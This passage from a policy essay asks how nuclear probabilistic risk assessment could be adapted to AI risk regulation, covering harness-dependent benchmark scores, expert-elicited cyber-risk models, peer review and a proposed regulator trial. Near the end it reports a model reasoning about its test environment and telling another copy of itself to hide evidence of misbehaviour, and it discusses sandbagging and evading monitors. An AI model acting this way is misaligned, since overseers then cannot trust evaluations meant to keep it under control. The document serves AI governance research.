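| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest.

ARC Prize runs a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, made up of unfamiliar puzzle games. A model is connected to the test by a harness, software that also manages what the model remembers between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent with one that also kept its internal reasoning. The gap was wider at low reasoning effort, with scores of 17.5 and 98.0 per cent.

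Both disagreements come from conventions, and a standard could settle them, as the NRC's handbook settles how many days to count for a failed diesel. Confusion over conventions has already led to misleading comparisons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes news coverage, including its own, that compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower figure came from the less favourable harness. Such choices can change scores a lot, as the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) indicates.

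However, a convention that suits one purpose may not suit another. ARC Prize uses the common harness to compare developers and now reports both results. A regulator worried about misuse would care more about the higher score, because a capable attacker would use whichever setup worked best. METR's standard rule on cheating is repeatable, but the top of the resulting interval is still eight times the bottom, and METR considers none of the three figures robust.

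The 24-fold spread did not change METR's conclusion that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of existing ones.

### Where AI risk estimates rest on judgement

A benchmark measures ability. To estimate risk, analysts must also consider who would misuse a model, against whom, and how well the victims could defend themselves. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyber attack, using a formula much like the one for a cut set:

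expected damage per year = attackers × attacks per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

The probability of success is itself a product, because an attacker must complete every step, such as getting into a network and running malicious code there. The researchers first used threat reports, past cases and expert review to estimate each factor for attackers with little or no help from AI. Then they estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task.

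The second step relied on expert judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the method, cites the nuclear industry as a precedent. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate the factors for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again.

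The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the value without AI, perhaps because they overlooked that value. Another gave the same answer however hard the benchmark task was. A reviewer could question both answers, but has no obvious way to correct an expert who expects more attackers than the others do.

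For the other eight scenarios, the researchers told a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, where the researchers could compare the model's estimates with those of human experts, its probabilities were within 6 per cent of the experts' on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. If two of the three quantities were 70 per cent lower and everything else agreed, the total would be 11 times lower. The published estimates of the increase in total risk differ by more than a factor of ten in places.

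That difference is about as large as the one between Teams A and B. Separate teams might differ more, because both sets of estimates went into the same model with the same starting values. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Some errors in AI risk models are easier to prevent than others. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent. But an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection.

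Suppose an attack has five steps, and analysts think an AI model is equally likely to be weak, with a 0.3 chance of completing each step, or strong, with a 0.9 chance. If they use the average of 0.6 for every step, they calculate a 0.08 chance that the attack succeeds. If they calculate the chance of completing all five steps for each case and then average the two results, they get 0.30, nearly four times as much. Team A's point estimate for its two diesels was too low for the same reason. Murray and colleagues partly avoid the problem by linking the steps to benchmark scores and by using one expert's estimates for all the factors in each simulation.

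A standard could therefore specify the harness and the rule on cheating and require analysts to deal with dependence, but it could not supply the number of attackers.

### What would each nuclear measure need?

The NRC's measures depend on conditions that exist only in part for AI.

| Measure | What it needs | Does AI have it? | Nearest existing practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements with grades | A defined end point and agreement on the stages of analysis | Some legal definitions of severe harm, but no agreed methods | The EU code of practice |
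| Peer review with recorded findings | Qualified reviewers, access, and a duty to respond | Few reviewers, with access on the developer's terms | METR's evaluations |
| Comparison across developers | A common risk measure and similar systems | Broadly similar systems, but no common risk measure | Benchmark leaderboards |
| A regulator's own model | Failure data, access and funded staff | Plenty of test data, little on severe harm, and too few staff | Published cyber-risk models and government tests |
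| Structured expert judgement | Experts in both AI and the hazard, with time to take part | A small number | The ransomware panel |

### Requirements with grades

Lawmakers have started to ask for risk assessments without saying how to do them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on signatories to model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues note that the code does not define these methods and that specialists disagree about what they are.

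California's SB 53 comes closer to setting a shared end point like the NRC's definition of core damage. According to Jackson and colleagues, the law covers risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and developers must publish their assessments. Developers could still use very different methods to decide whether their models pose such a risk.

A regulator could begin with omissions, which the ASME/ANS standard handles well. Three invented requirements show how grades might work.

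| Subject | Lower grade | Higher grade |
|---|---|---|
| Test conditions | State the harness, the reasoning effort and the rule on cheating | Also repeat the calculation with the setup that gives the model its best score |
| Links between steps | State which steps the analysts treated as independent | Estimate how success at one step affects the chance of success at the next |
| Expert estimates | Give the reason for each estimate | Use a structured panel and record every member's estimate |

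These three requirements would reveal when a developer's choice of harness makes its results look better, and would prevent the error in the five-step example. But two developers could reach the higher grade on all three and still produce estimates of total damage that differ by a factor of ten.

The nuclear committee took nine years to produce its 2022 edition, which would be far too slow for AI tests. A regulator could keep lasting principles in the standard and put test conventions in a separate handbook that its staff could revise quickly. Participants in the workshop also wanted standard templates for reporting evaluations. A regulator could introduce these before anyone agreed on how to model risk.

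### Peer review with recorded findings

OpenAI let METR test the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and another version that METR calls "railfree". METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. OpenAI answered questions about its safety practices and shared reports of internal incidents. Unlike a nuclear peer reviewer, who reads someone else's analysis, METR ran its own tests.

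But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says it and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that the review changed none of METR's conclusions. METR also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information.

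Nuclear licensees have influence over their reviewers too, but they must resolve each finding or explain why it does not matter before they use the PRA in a request to the NRC. An AI regulator that copied the review but not this duty would let developers ignore the reviewers' findings.

An AI regulator would also have to find reviewers. Power companies lend one another analysts, but AI developers may be much less willing to show a competitor how their models work. Independent evaluators could do the reviews instead, but they could become dependent on the companies that hire them. Workshop participants objected to any organisation both supporting a developer and auditing it, a conflict that the NRC found in at least one nuclear peer review during its pilot. Jackson and colleagues suggest assigning evaluators at random. A regulator could also have its own staff grade a few assessments before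 they see the reviewers' grades, as the NRC did in the pilot.

### Comparison across developers

The NRC compared how important each component was to risk at similar plants, looking for outliers. To compare AI developers in the same way, a regulator would need them all to report the same measure of risk. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that published estimates were largely limited to what AI models can do. They regard these estimates as inputs to a risk model, which should output a likelihood and an amount of harm.

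In one respect, risk estimates should be easier to compare between AI developers than between nuclear plants. Two plants may have different pumps, so their estimates may differ for good reasons. But attackers and their victims are much the same whichever company built the AI model. A regulator could ask every developer how much a model that solves a certain benchmark task would raise an attacker's chance of completing a certain step of an attack. The answer should depend little on who made the model, so a developer with an unusually low estimate would need to justify it.

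With only a handful of leading developers to compare, it would be hard to say what counts as unusual. The comparison would also miss any error they all shared. An AI model that does well on the test problems behind a benchmark leaderboard may do less well against real, defended targets.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement on priorities may matter more than agreement on totals. Two risk models might give very different figures for annual damage but rank three safeguards in the same order, and a regulator could use that ranking to decide which safeguard to require first. It would still need a rough estimate of the total risk to decide whether an AI model was too dangerous to release. Rankings can also disagree, as those of Teams A and B did over the diesels and the valve.

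### A regulator's own model

The NRC needed more than 70 SPAR models because plants differ. An AI regulator might need one model per scenario instead of one per developer. The models built by Murray and colleagues work this way. They take the benchmark score as an input, so an analyst can enter any developer's score and recalculate.

It is less clear how many scenarios would be enough. Workshop participants warned that a chosen set may cover only a fraction of the possible harms, in which case the total is a lower bound. The NRC has a similar problem with accidents its analysts have not thought of, but a reactor has a fixed purpose and a known layout, which make its possible accidents easier to list.

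The SPAR models also draw on decades of national failure data. A tester can run an AI model thousands of times in the month between two tests of a diesel generator, so data on ordinary failures are plentiful. But all copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so a thousand runs on similar tasks reveal less than tests of a thousand independent machines would. There are few data of any kind on severe harm. Jackson and colleagues add that vulnerability databases typically do not record whether AI contributed. As attackers start to use AI routinely, analysts will also find it harder to estimate how much damage the attackers would have done without it.

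New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and should provide some of the missing data, because developers will have to report critical safety incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute runs cyber ranges, which workshop participants welcomed as closer to real conditions than ordinary benchmarks. Tests on these ranges could help a regulator estimate the chance that an AI model completes a step of an attack, but not how many people will attempt an attack.

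Workshop participants thought risk modelling and AI evaluation were both under-resourced and would struggle to keep up. The NRC has had trouble keeping its models current even though nuclear plants change slowly.

### Structured expert judgement

A regulator could copy this measure soonest because researchers have already tried it. The ransomware panel also had the same problem as the Livermore earthquake study, where extreme opinions pulled up the mean. The mean of the human experts' total risk was above the middle half of their combined distribution.

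The seismic committee had evaluators justify the weight they gave each rival model, with reviewers watching from the start. Murray and colleagues gave every expert equal weight, which avoids favouritism but does not test whether an extreme view is well supported. An AI regulator could add evaluators and reviewers for the few factors that matter most.

An AI regulator could hardly do this for everything. The ransomware model alone needed up to 50 estimates from each expert in each round, and the process takes weeks or months. Workshop participants thought that useful estimates required people who knew both the hazard and AI, and that such people were very rare.

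Language models are a cheap substitute for a human panel, but Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity in using AI to estimate the danger of AI. The answers depend on the model's training data, and more capable models might recognise that they are being used in a risk assessment. Five personas of one language model are also much less independent than five people. They might be useful for a first draft, which would help a human panel decide where to spend its time.

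### Proposals for PRA-style assessment

Several researchers want to combine these elements. Touzet and colleagues outline one option in which regulators would require developers to model their risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with a preset risk limit. Behrens and Özcan found in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that governments commonly define an acceptable level of risk in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, and that companies must show they meet it. When they wrote, before the recent state laws, AI companies mostly governed themselves.

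When the NRC considers a change to a plant, it treats boundaries such as a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year as indicative, though Behrens and Özcan describe this one as a level that American operators must demonstrate. The NRC also requires defence in depth and safety margins. An AI regulator that set a numerical limit without comparable requirements would rely on its risk estimates more heavily than the NRC does.

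All five industries that Touzet and colleagues studied combine estimates of probability with fixed tests that a system must pass. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines can stay watertight and recover from flooding, does not accept probabilistic assessments as evidence because nobody can verify them. Touzet and colleagues would like similarly firm guarantees against the worst AI risks, but they concede that current AI systems cannot provide them, because developers train the systems on data instead of designing each part and so do not fully understand how they work.

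Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, have produced a workbook that assessors can use now. The assessor goes through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, and traces how each could lead to harm. Because data are so scarce, they estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. For likelihood, Touzet and colleagues report this formula:

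P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if someone misuses it)

Bands suit the state of knowledge better than a figure such as 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. But if each band spans a factor of ten, two teams whose estimates differ by a factor of eight may choose the same band, which would hide their disagreement from readers. A difference of only 10 per cent may also put two estimates in different bands, as can happen with a nuclear finding near the boundary between white and yellow. Assessors should therefore keep the estimates and reasons behind each band, and the workbook makes this easier.

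### Would the numbers be misleading?

Critics of this approach can point out that engineers designed PRA for machines whose parts don't change. Wisakanto and colleagues, who favour adapting PRA, compare modelling an advanced AI system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Attackers and defenders also adapt, so a model of one typical attack can soon become outdated.

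A regulator can deal with part of this by requiring updates to risk models. Workshop participants preferred to revise a model when something important changed, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or the discovery of a new kind of attack, rather than only on a fixed schedule. AI lacks a record of catastrophes to test its risk models against, but nobody can verify a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁶ either, and the NRC still finds PRA useful for locating weak points.

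The harder problem is that an AI system may influence the evidence about itself, whereas a diesel generator cannot deliberately underperform in a test. Touzet and colleagues expect risk models to become less reliable if AI systems routinely underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI's incident reports included attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour. METR might become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

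In an invented example, a regulator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. A safe model passes the tests 90 per cent of the time.

| Team's assumption | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models usually reveal themselves | 10 per cent | 2.7 per cent |
| Dangerous models hide it well | 90 per cent | 20 per cent |

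The teams see the same test result, but their conclusions differ by a factor of seven. Rules about harnesses or cheating would not resolve this difference, and neither would rerunning the test. METR says outsiders need deep access to a developer's internal systems to check whether models are learning to evade monitoring.

The objection is therefore much stronger when a regulator uses a risk estimate to certify a model as safe than when it uses one to decide which safeguards to strengthen. Jackson and colleagues make a similar distinction. An estimate that leaves out some harms can still help a regulator set priorities, but a safety limit needs cautious assumptions and an upper bound. A regulator could require developers to build risk models for several years before it set any limit on the results.

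### A trial that a regulator could run

Before writing a standard, a regulator could find out how much AI risk models disagree, and why. It would choose one AI model and one scenario, such as a type of ransomware attack for which nobody has published estimates. Five teams would assess the risk without seeing one another's work. They might come from the developer, the regulator, two independent evaluators and a cybersecurity company. Each would have the same access and would estimate the expected annual damage, the chance of success at each step and the effect of three possible safeguards.

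The teams would make the calculation three times before comparing notes.

| Stage | What the teams do | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build their own models and choose their own test results | The full spread |
| 2 | Recalculate with test results from one harness and one rule on cheating | How much of the spread comes from test conventions |
| 3 | Recalculate with one list of attack steps and one set of starting values without AI | How much comes from the structure and baseline data |
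| 4 | Exchange models and try one another's remaining inputs | Which judgements explain the rest |

If the spread fell from 50 to 5 at the second stage, the regulator should first write a standard for testing. If it fell only to 40, the regulator would do better to spend its money on expert panels or better data on attacks. Each team repeats its own calculation, so the regulator can see how each change affects each estimate, which it could not do by comparing two separate groups of five. Five teams would still be too few to show how large the spread usually is.

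The regulator could add a test of peer review. Two groups of reviewers would separately grade the first-stage models against draft requirements and write findings, without knowing the teams' totals. After the fourth stage, the regulator could check whether the reviewers had identified the assumptions that made the teams' totals differ.

The regulator should also test some predictions against what people do. Jackson and colleagues suggest partly validating risk models with uplift studies, which measure how much an AI model helps people with a task. Before a study, each team would predict what share of novices would complete one step of the attack, in a safe copy of a company network, with the AI model's help. If one team predicted 30 per cent and another 60 per cent, a study with 40 participants would identify the more accurate team about 97 per cent of the time, provided that one of the two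 was right. The study would provide almost no evidence about whether a much harder step succeeds once in a thousand attempts or once in ten thousand, or about how many criminals would try. Those figures would still depend on judgement, as estimates for the easiest operator actions did in the simulator experiments.

Before the trial, the regulator would write down two or three decisions, such as whether to require a certain safeguard. Afterwards, it would count how often the teams' estimates led to different choices. It could publish the spread of estimates, the reasons for it and the decisions affected, and share details useful to attackers only with trusted technical bodies. When the next major AI model appeared, the regulator could repeat the trial with some of the same teams and some new ones. If the returning teams agreed more closely but the new teams did not, the returning teams might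 have learned from one another's earlier answers.
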